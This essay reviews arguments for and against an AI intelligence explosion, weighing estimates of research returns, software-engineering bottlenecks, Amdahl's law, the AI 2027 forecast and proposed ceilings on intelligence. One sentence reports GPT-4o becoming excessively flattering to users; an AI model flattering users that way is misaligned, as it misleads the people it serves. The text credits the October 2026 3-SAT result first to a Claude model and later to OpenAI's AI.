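Nobody has yet automated all of AI research, so the estimates of *r* use data on research done by humans. Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers in each field as a measure of research effort and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software efficiency improved. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. At those values, if the first doubling takes six months, as in the table, ten doublings would take about 21 to 38 months.

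These estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the true value has a 90% chance of lying between about 1.1 and 3.2. The equivalent ranges for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so both include values at which progress fades.

These ranges capture only part of the possible error, because the data is poor. A count of papers about language misses ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models depend on a technique called residual connections, which owes much to work on computer vision. The count also misses much of the unpublished work inside companies. For software progress, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate and had to assume it was constant.

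They also estimated *r* without counting papers, by comparing software progress from 2022 to 2025 with the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute. Their figures put *r* at about 1. This method misses research done outside OpenAI, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher. Still, the argument looks weaker when a different measure of effort brings *r* down to the threshold.

Chan and colleagues turn the estimates from papers into a forecast. They use the growth equation

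d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The number λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Under full automation *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises only if λ is greater than β, and since *r* is λ divided by β, this is the same threshold of 1.

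Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months.

But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some discoveries have to wait for others, as Chan and colleagues themselves note. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which would still be an intelligence explosion. With a λ well below 1, the speed-up would take longer still.

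Forethought looked at a wider range of evidence, and its central estimates of *r* include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Each estimate covers training or problem-solving efficiency in one narrow field. Allowing for improvements after training and for new capabilities, Forethought guessed that *r* is currently between 1 and 4.

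It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more hardware every year. They could look for algorithms that work only at larger scales, and there may be fewer easy discoveries left once the scale stops growing. The adjustment is a judgement, but it matters a great deal because the original range started at the threshold and the new one extends both below and above it.

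In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that algorithms at a leading company improved three- to fourfold a year while research labour grew about 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. A vast AI workforce could achieve a great deal if the extra labour caused most of that improvement, but would add little if the hardware did. Past data cannot easily separate the two effects, because labour and hardware grew together.

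Ho and Whitfill called for experiments. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would show how far small tests can replace large ones. They also wanted to know how much of past software progress came from better data, since a large share would make an intelligence explosion less likely. These experiments would provide much better evidence than counts of papers. But testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could do it.

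### What the argument needs

The calculation assumes that AI can do all of AI research. Chan and colleagues support this with a trend in how long a person would need for the tasks that AI systems can complete. This time first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, AI systems will handle projects that take a person several months by mid-2028. Some necessary tasks might not follow the trend, but an explosion may not require automating all of them. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others from July 2026, in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth even though some tasks are hard to automate.

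Research must also be able to continue on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the usual condition on *r* is enough only if extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Under one standard assumption about how well labour can replace compute, Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall by two-thirds, to below 1 in every case. The calculation also ignores the generation time by assuming that the AI researchers can use every improvement immediately.

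An intelligence explosion also requires *r* to stay above 1 for more than a couple of doublings. Forethought argues that there is probably plenty of room for improvement, since humans were only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and nothing suggests that they are close to the best possible. It also points out that the first AI systems able to automate research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave room for more efficient training. These are reasons to expect some improvement beyond human level, but they do not establish how many doublings there will be.

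The model also has to hold at rates of progress no one has observed. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion could multiply research effort many times within months. Taken literally, the equation then predicts infinite progress in a finite time. But real experiments take time to run, however many researchers there are.

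Perhaps the weakest step in the argument is the one from more researchers to more intelligent ones. In the simplest version of the model, ten doublings mean that the same chips can run a thousand times as many copies of an AI system. Ho and Whitfill point out that endless copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would achieve very little. Gains in training efficiency do let companies build more capable models, but Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth doubling the workforce, which they call "potentially questionable". The error could go either way, since one brilliant researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

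Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. More capable AI systems can take over a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient ones get more done on the tasks they have already taken over. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. Recent data suggests that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency is borderline. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, and the biggest source of uncertainty is how quickly efficiency is improving in frontier models. Much of the data that could settle this is held by the companies that build these models.

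## The software engineers' case from complexity and debugging

Growth models represent the quality of AI software as a single number and assume that more research raises it. Many software engineers distrust these models because the parts of a large program affect each other, and improving one part often breaks another.

In 2015, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, told readers of the technology site Slashdot that the singularity was science fiction, and not very good science fiction, according to Silicon UK's *Linux Founder* (2015). "Unending exponential growth?" he asked. "What drugs are those people on?" He was attacking the claim that improvement has no upper bound, which few proponents make. He also expected neural networks to remain specialised tools for jobs such as recognising language and patterns, with nothing human-like about them, and general-purpose language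 models have since proved that wrong. Better arguments come from a much older literature on why large programs are hard to build and keep working.

### Complexity that grows with capability

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that the better scientists understand intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. They called this the "complexity brake."

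AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware. To get that software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Researchers had barely begun to understand the brain in detail, so science would have to accelerate massively for them to succeed by 2045, when Kurzweil expected the singularity.

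Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of *The Singularity Is Near*. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued more usefully that people can model a system without understanding it. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but language models support the general point. Companies have so far been able to build them by training networks on text, even though the people who do this cannot fully explain how the resulting networks work.

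Engineers have a version of the brake that does not depend on understanding the brain. From the late 1960s, the computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how IBM's OS/360, one of the largest programs of its day, changed between releases, which led to Lehman's laws of software evolution. According to two of them, a program that people use in the real world must keep changing or it becomes less useful, and its complexity grows as it changes unless someone works to reduce it.

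That work takes time away from improvements. Suppose upkeep takes 10% of a team's effort on the first version and 10 percentage points more on each later one. By the fifth version, only half of the effort goes into improvements, so the team has to be 1.8 times as productive to improve the program at the original rate. A programmer in the online discussion of Tomasik's chart imagined the same thing happening to an AI system. It might take a day to go from an IQ of 100 to 101, but at 200 it might spend months scanning its own code and experimenting with cut-down versions of itself to gain one more point.

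Fred Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that better tools help less than people expect. Accidental complexity comes from the way programmers have to work, such as with awkward languages or slow machines, and good tools can remove it. Essential complexity belongs to the problem itself. For example, a payroll program has to handle every tax rule and exception, whatever language it is written in. Brooks pointed out that removing all the accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of their effort. By this reasoning, working out exactly what the code should do would remain the hard part even if an AI system could write code instantly.

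But Brooks was writing about tools that help a person think. An AI system that can do the thinking could also speed up the essential work. Lehman's law has an exception for teams that work on reducing complexity. People tend to put this work off because it is tedious and adds no new features, but a company with plenty of cheap AI labour could do it constantly. AI agents could also redesign a tangled program from scratch, which few companies can afford today. The agents would need very thorough tests, since old code often contains fixes for problems that nobody wrote down.

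Neural networks also differ from the programs Lehman studied. People wrote OS/360 line by line, but a language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, which come from training. A company can train a new model from scratch instead of building on the old model's weights.

The software around the network adds complexity, though. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on training language models, writes in *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that GPT-4 was a single set of weights that answered every query, while ChatGPT now also needs search, memory and a way to run code. He expects each added layer to reduce the effect of any one change.

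Lambert supports the brake by quoting a claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since, though he allows that this may be an extreme case. The claim is weak evidence about AI because the figures measure patents per person, and an AI workforce could grow much faster than the human population ever did.

### Debugging code as clever as its author

In *The Elements of Programming Style*, a 1970s textbook, Brian Kernighan and P. J. Plauger remarked that debugging is twice as hard as writing a program. It follows that people who write the cleverest code they can are not clever enough to debug it.

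An AI system that modifies a system as complex as itself would have this problem. It could design a successor at the limit of its ability and miss some of the bugs, or design something simpler. Bugs could also build up from one generation to the next. For example, if the code that grades a model's answers during training has a bug, the model learns from wrong grades. It may then be worse at writing the grading code for its successor.

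The programmer who discussed Tomasik's chart said that expecting a program to have a natural talent for improving programs is like expecting people to be experts in genetic engineering because they are made of DNA.

Another participant gave a better reason to expect an AI system to have an advantage. It could check every line of code, find every place that calls a function and note why each variable exists. People can do this, but it takes a lot of working memory or is extremely boring. The programmer answered that the first human-level neural networks might have no more working memory than a person and might have to take notes. Other participants added that people could also use software for the boring jobs.

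That exchange came before language models could write useful code. Today's models can take in far more code at once than a person can keep in mind, and many copies can run tests around the clock. Finding out how much this helps with bugs in very large programs requires tests on real code.

Training offers a way around Kernighan's problem. Researchers could not have written the weights of today's models by hand, and they cannot debug a model by reading its weights. They have still produced better models year after year by changing the training and measuring the results. An AI system could do the same without fully understanding its successor.

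This method has its own kind of debugging, which can be slow. Lambert says companies add new abilities to a model gradually, by training and sometimes merging many saved versions, and can easily spoil one quality while improving another. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering to its users in 2025. But when Lambert and his colleagues trained a model called Tülu 3, they found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find and doubts that anyone could have reached it by steadily improving a score.

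A developer who wants to fix a trained model often has to run an experiment instead of reading the code. A more intelligent developer might need fewer experiments, but each one would still take time.

### Better tools, more ambitious projects

Programmers have been automating their own work for decades, yet the work is still hard. A programmer in an online discussion said this is because people demand more complicated programs as the tools improve. Better ways to analyse code soon become part of everyone's languages and tools, and programmers would have very easy jobs by now if programs had stayed the same. But the programs have become more complicated, and about the same share of projects fail. The programmer added that every so often a new product promises to let anyone write software, and ten years later professionals are paid to fix what people made with it.

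This is a reason to doubt that progress will jump when an AI system begins to work on AI. By then, engineers will already have been using slightly weaker systems for the same work.

The tests researchers use to measure AI get harder in a similar way. In Lambert's account, the leading models score 0 to 5% when a hard new test comes out, and newer models soon score above 20%. Companies target these tests directly, and may pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks practically identical to the test questions. A steep rise in scores may therefore show only that companies can solve the problems they concentrate on, and Lambert expects each new task to cost more than the last.

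Still, a team can face as many crises as it did on its last project and build a program ten times as capable. If a company uses better tools to attempt a more ambitious AI system and succeeds, it has a more capable system to help build the next one. The engineers' experience is therefore better evidence against a sudden jump than against steady acceleration.

### More workers, more coordination

Brooks's law, from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it, some tasks cannot be divided, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers, who would form about 200 trillion pairs.

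Organisations avoid this by dividing people into teams with managers, but then somebody has to divide up the work. Lambert used this as one argument against a fast takeoff in the March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four AI agents gains a great deal. A few people can get more out of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem soon. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions, so the thousandth agent may add little to what the first hundred found.

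Some engineers already run dozens of agents. Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, mentions Steve Yegge's Gas Town, which coordinates 20 to 30 coding agents in seven specialised roles, and says such systems can bring real gains but don't do so automatically.

Part of Brooks's law may not apply to AI. A new employee can take weeks to learn a large project, but a company can copy an agent that already has the relevant information. Some work is also easy to divide. A reader of Lambert's essay asked about tasks whose results are easy to check, where a company could use huge numbers of agents without much difficulty. If much of AI research can be divided into such tasks, coordination will be a smaller problem for AI agents than it is for people.

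In the growth equation, the need to coordinate lowers λ, the benefit of having more researchers at once. Brooks's experience suggests that λ is well below 1, whereas Chan and colleagues used 1.40. Better technology may let more researchers work usefully in parallel, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the speed of that change as a further condition for an explosion.

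### The slowest step

Even perfectly coordinated workers have to wait for steps that they cannot divide among themselves. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl showed how much such steps limit the benefit of extra processors. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* gives the example of a job in which 5% of the work must happen in sequence. However many processors share the rest, the job cannot run more than 20 times faster, because 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

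The same reasoning applies when AI speeds up only some of the steps in a process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes half of a 100-day job 100 times faster, that half takes half a day, but the other half still takes 50 days. The whole job takes 50.5 days, so AI only makes it about twice as fast.

| Share of the work made 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole job | Limit if that share took no time at all |
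|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | about 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | about 50 times | 100 times |

Very large speed-ups therefore require AI to help with almost everything. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, depends on such speed-ups. They estimated how long each stage of progress would take people working without AI or extra chips, and then how much AI would accelerate it. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), an online post by a user called snewman, collects their median figures:

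| Stage | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI at the start of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| From AI that beats the best programmers to AI that beats the best AI researchers | 3.4 years | 5 times |
| From there to AI vastly better than the best AI researchers | 19 years | 25 times |
| From there to AI much better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 times |

If each stage ran at its starting speed throughout, all three would take about 22 months instead of 117 years.

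*Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, by the same writer, describes a case in which AI is vastly superhuman at 150 of the activities in AI research, moderately superhuman at 40 more, and little better than people, or worse, at the remaining ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast, and the three stages in the table would take about 29 months, which would be only a modest delay. If they make up 10% of the work, progress can be at most 10 times as fast, and the stages would take about twelve years, which would rule out a fast takeoff.

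The forecasters had anticipated this objection. Even if researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI cannot speed this up at all, AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments, because each one would teach researchers more. Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same, but researchers can change what they do.

Snewman replied that AI research involves many other activities, such as collecting data, designing tests and checking safety, and that doing one very well does not always make up for being slow at another. Choosing good experiments is also an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire late.

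In *Updates from comments on AI 2027*, snewman withdrew part of the argument in response to comments. The forecast's milestones were more demanding than they had seemed. An AI system counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it beats people at every activity in the job, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest. Once such a system exists, no human step is left to slow it down, but this definition also makes the milestone harder to reach. Ryan Greenblatt thought the system would probably have to match or beat the best human experts at basically everything except vision. The bottlenecks described by Amdahl's law therefore delay full automation more than they slow progress afterwards.

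Snewman, who had never worked at an AI company, still found the highest speed-ups hard to believe but admitted that this could be a failure of intuition.

The original post also appealed to Hofstadter's law, a joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. One of the people behind *AI 2027* answered that applying the law would have made their past forecasts worse. Three years earlier they had expected artificial general intelligence around 2060, and had since moved the date to about 2031. Snewman replied that rapid progress also reveals previously unnoticed details, so the goal may be further away than it looked.

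### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but argues that a runaway process has three more specific requirements: models must keep producing better models, each round must bring a larger gain than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to undermine all three, so that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

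Much of Lambert's case is that the automated part of research is narrow. Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets agents run experiments to lower a model's "loss", a measure of its prediction errors. Agents do well at this because they have a single number to improve. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, and a lower loss does not guarantee a model that people find more useful. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of techniques for automating the design of neural networks, caused excitement during his doctoral studies from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job.

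Lambert also doubts that companies would give AI systems full control of billions of dollars' worth of compute. He thinks people will always decide who gets these resources, though he does not consider this a large source of friction.

Lambert had made a similar case in *State of play of AI progress*, written in response to *AI 2027*. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players, could far exceed human ability because it only had to deal with the game. AI research has no such clear boundaries. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and sometimes risk a large training run on a hunch.

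A reader who thought a rapid explosion likely replied in the comments. *AI 2027* assumes that perfect coding would make AI research only about five times as fast, and the reader thought a threefold speed-up more likely. The larger speed-ups come from later systems that beat people at all of AI research, including its messy parts.

The reader did not think such systems were very far away. GPT-4 came only about ten years after AlexNet, an early success of modern neural networks in recognising images, though growing compute drove much of that progress. Companies could also train AI systems in research judgement, for example by having them predict the results of training runs or by rewarding ideas that improve small models. And if AI researchers found ways to save more compute than they used, companies would have good reason to give them compute.

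Lambert answered that he doubted even the fivefold speed-up and thought faster research came from more compute, not more ability. He also doubted that the skills AI was gaining would lead to better scientific reasoning and intuition. The reader saw that this might be their main disagreement. Without progress on those abilities, AI systems would get stuck before they could take over research.

Lambert's expectations for the near future changed between the two essays. In April 2025 he predicted a great deal of progress but no obvious acceleration. By March 2026 he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, with AI taking over basic research on models, including some decisions about their design. He still did not expect a fast takeoff, because the next stage would require either that people coordinate thousands of agents or that AI discover a fundamentally new approach. But AI that writes code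 and runs experiments also helps people look for new approaches, so they may find one sooner than Lambert expects.

### Automation that outruns its bottlenecks

The examples of Amdahl's law assume that AI never gets better at the slow part of the work, but in reality it keeps taking over new tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this ongoing automation in a model of the whole economy. In the model, advances in one area of research, such as computer chips, make research in other areas more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to new ideas.

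*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, reports some surprisingly low thresholds. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every part of the economy, 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods. In one rough calculation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

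These figures do not refute the engineers' argument, because they come from a version of the model without bottlenecks. That version combines tasks using the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If AI does half of the tasks 100 times faster, the formula multiplies output by 100^0.5, or 10, while Amdahl's law gives only about 2. If AI does 90% of the tasks 100 times faster, Cobb-Douglas gives about 63 and Amdahl's law about 9.

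Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important. Where bottlenecks exist, each additional AI worker contributes less and growth gradually slows. But in their model, automating new tasks fast enough can offset this.

Amdahl's law helps explain why. If 10% of the work remains at human speed, the whole process can become at most 10 times as fast. If AI halves that remainder to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times, and at 2.5% it is 40. The limit doubles every year if the remainder halves every year, but its growth rate falls if each halving takes longer than the one before.

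The model shows that an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks, but not that one is likely. If the feedback is only just strong enough to make growth explosive in the mathematical sense, the growth may still take many decades to become dramatic. The model is not independent support for Forethought's analysis, which Davidson co-wrote.

Engineers have some reason to expect the last tasks to take disproportionately long. They joke that the first 90% of a program takes 90% of the time and the last 10% takes the other 90%. Lambert's estimate of the effort needed for the last 1 to 3% of a model's performance fits that pattern.

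Greenblatt, by contrast, expects AI to fully automate nearly all tasks at around the same time, apart from vision and physical work. Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecast, gives a reason to think so in *Updates from comments on AI 2027*. Coding projects that take people months are often vague, and it is hard to check whether they are on track before they are finished. An AI system that could complete such projects would already have many of the skills needed for the rest of AI research.

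## The case that intelligence has a ceiling

Some critics argue that no single system can keep increasing its own intelligence, or that physics and mathematics set an upper limit. Either claim, if true, would rule out strictly unlimited self-improvement, whereas bugs and bottlenecks can slow it without ever stopping it.

### Minds that depend on their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Yudkowsky quoted much of it and replied point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

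Chollet argues that all intelligence is specialised, with each species' intelligence suited to its own way of life. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture never develop normal human abilities. If a mind depends this much on its body and upbringing, a better brain can bring only limited gains, just as a faster conveyor belt does not by itself make a factory more productive.

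Chollet also argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and science. People with extremely high IQs do not gain power in proportion to their IQ. No individual could build human-level AI alone. He expects that an AI system will likewise be unable to build something greater than itself, because that takes civilisation as a whole.

If this is right, an AI system that improves only its own "brain" will stall once its data and tools stop improving. But AI companies improve the data, tools and chips along with the model. Culture is also much easier to pass on to a language model than to a person, who needs decades to learn it. In October 2026 an internal Claude model disproved a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on since 1999. The model drew on accumulated human knowledge, as Chollet would expect, and the resulting paper, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time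 Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), lists 92 references. But nobody in the field had managed to disprove the conjecture in 27 years.

Chollet supports the point about specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to this argument, calling the theorem trivial because it is about random problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, and that some methods can learn many more of them than others can.

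His example is predicting whether a coin will land heads. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and bad for most others. Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It starts at 50%, gets close to 73% after a couple of hundred flips of that coin, and works just as well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule misses. Each of these predictors is more general than the last, although none would beat chance over every possible sequence. The theorem does not prevent an AI system from being more general than a person.

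Yudkowsky also thinks that geniuses are poor evidence about the limits of intelligence. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but humans still reached the Moon. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go from scratch by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players within three days, so the best human performance is not always a ceiling, at least in a board game.

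Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in an interview (*François Chollet*, AI Podcast Clips), but says that when one part of a system gets better, another part becomes the bottleneck. This is an argument about speed, and it would hold even if intelligence had no ceiling.

### Compilers that compile themselves

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different case in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen writes in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that the essay is about the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. According to AISafety.info's *Is recursive self-improvement possible?*, Chiang puts AI systems in the same class as compilers, which can improve themselves only up to a point.

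A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces faster programs than the old one does. The new compiler is a program too, so it can go through the same process:

1. The old compiler translates the new compiler's code. The result works but runs slowly, like everything the old compiler produces.
2. This slow copy translates the same code again, and the result runs fast.
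3. The fast copy translates the code once more. The result is identical to the copy it came from.

The slow and fast copies of the compiler follow the same rules, so they produce the same output, and further rounds change nothing. Programmers check for errors by comparing the last two copies, which should be identical.

An AI system that could only apply one fixed method to itself would stop improving in the same way. This may well describe a model that keeps polishing its own drafts. But an AI researcher, unlike a compiler, can come up with new ways to make programs faster. Each new idea changes the code, so the process can start again. The AISafety.info explainer points out that an AI system could improve itself this way without understanding or editing all of its own code. For example, it could improve the code that collects training data or defines the shape of the network.

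Chiang's comparison therefore shows that applying a system to itself is not enough to improve it without limit, but it leaves open whether new ideas will run out.

### Growth through societies of minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think the usual picture of one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as larger groups of primates, then language, then writing and institutions. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents.

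Part of their evidence comes from their study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often resembled a debate in which several voices questioned and corrected each other, and strengthening this tendency made the models more accurate. Models also began to reason this way when training rewarded them only for correct answers. These results fit the idea that good reasoning is social, though one could also describe each model as a single mind that has learned to check its work.

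If Evans and colleagues are right, forecasters should look for an intelligence explosion in a whole population of people and machines. But a population can also become more intelligent, and their argument includes no limit on that growth. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) also treats intelligence as emerging from many interacting parts, and concludes that its expansion has no end in principle.

A society of AI agents might even grow faster than a single mind. Evans and colleagues note that an agent can copy itself, split a hard problem among the copies and combine the results. The 20 million automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would also be such a society.

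However, large groups do not always think better than individuals. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. He blames their loss on the slowness of human speech, which AI agents might avoid by sharing information more directly.

### From more intelligent to better at making intelligence

Good's argument needs the proportionality thesis, which links intelligence to design ability. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that Turing was only somewhat better at design, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would design nothing of importance.

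In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue for a long time, and that a few comparisons of this kind cannot show that growth will do so. He gives several reasons to expect it to slow, including physical limits and the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas.

Thorstad's criticism weakens the case for endless growth but does not show how far growth would go. The next table extends Chalmers's series of shrinking gains, which starts at 10%.

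| Size of each percentage gain compared with the last | Ability after endless generations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times the starting level |
| 80% | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 7 times |
| 99% | about 17,000 times |

The proportionality thesis fails in every row of the table, and intelligence has a ceiling in each. Self-improvement makes little difference in the first two rows. In the last row, it raises intelligence so far that someone living through it might not notice the limit. Nobody has measured AI progress well enough to distinguish a figure of 95% from one of 99%.

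### Physical limits and unanswerable questions

Physics sets limits on computing. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a computer that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, a computer at the physical limit could do about 7,000 times as many calculations as the brain on the same power. Some designs could in principle avoid erasing bits and do even more.

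The speed of light is another limit, because the parts of a large computer have to wait for signals from each other. But light travels more than two million times faster than the fastest signals in human nerves. These limits rule out infinite intelligence, but they do not put the ceiling anywhere near human level. Yudkowsky accepts that even the most intelligent system would eventually run out of matter and usable energy.

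Some problems cannot be solved in general, however fast the computer. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Rice's theorem later extended this to nearly any question about what programs do. An AI system therefore cannot have a procedure that reliably determines, for every possible successor, whether it would be an improvement.

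The theorem does not stop an AI system from improving itself, because the system can test the successors it builds or choose designs simple enough to prove things about. Human engineers are bound by the same theorem and still make better AI systems. Yudkowsky's standard reply to arguments of this kind is to ask why they do not also rule out human intelligence.

### Problems that get harder very quickly

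A more serious argument comes from the study of how much work problems require, which has shown that some problems have a minimum that no amount of intelligence can reduce. For example, any method that sorts a list of *n* items by comparing them in pairs needs at least roughly *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case. If improving AI means solving problems whose difficulty rises very steeply, each improvement may take far more computing power than the last.

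3-SAT is the standard example of a problem where the work rises steeply as the problem grows. A computer has to decide whether any combination of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition has three terms. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. By this method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

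In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* greater than zero, so no method can avoid exponential growth. Researchers have shown that if the hypothesis is true, many other problems must be hard too.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows in proportion to *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which is eventually smaller than *cn* for any fixed *c*. The result also refuted a stronger version of the hypothesis. Arguments for a limit on AI that relied on either version have lost that support, although Fortnow notes that the other problems may still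 be as hard as researchers thought.

This does not make 3-SAT easy in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The algorithm also gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

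P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, remains open. Most experts think they cannot, but a proof of this would not show that AI must stop near human level. It would apply to the hardest cases, and useful problems often have structure that makes them easier. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that we are running out of real-world problems that would need P = NP. Any limits on computers also apply to people, so the difficulty of a problem is not by itself a reason to expect AI to stop where people have.

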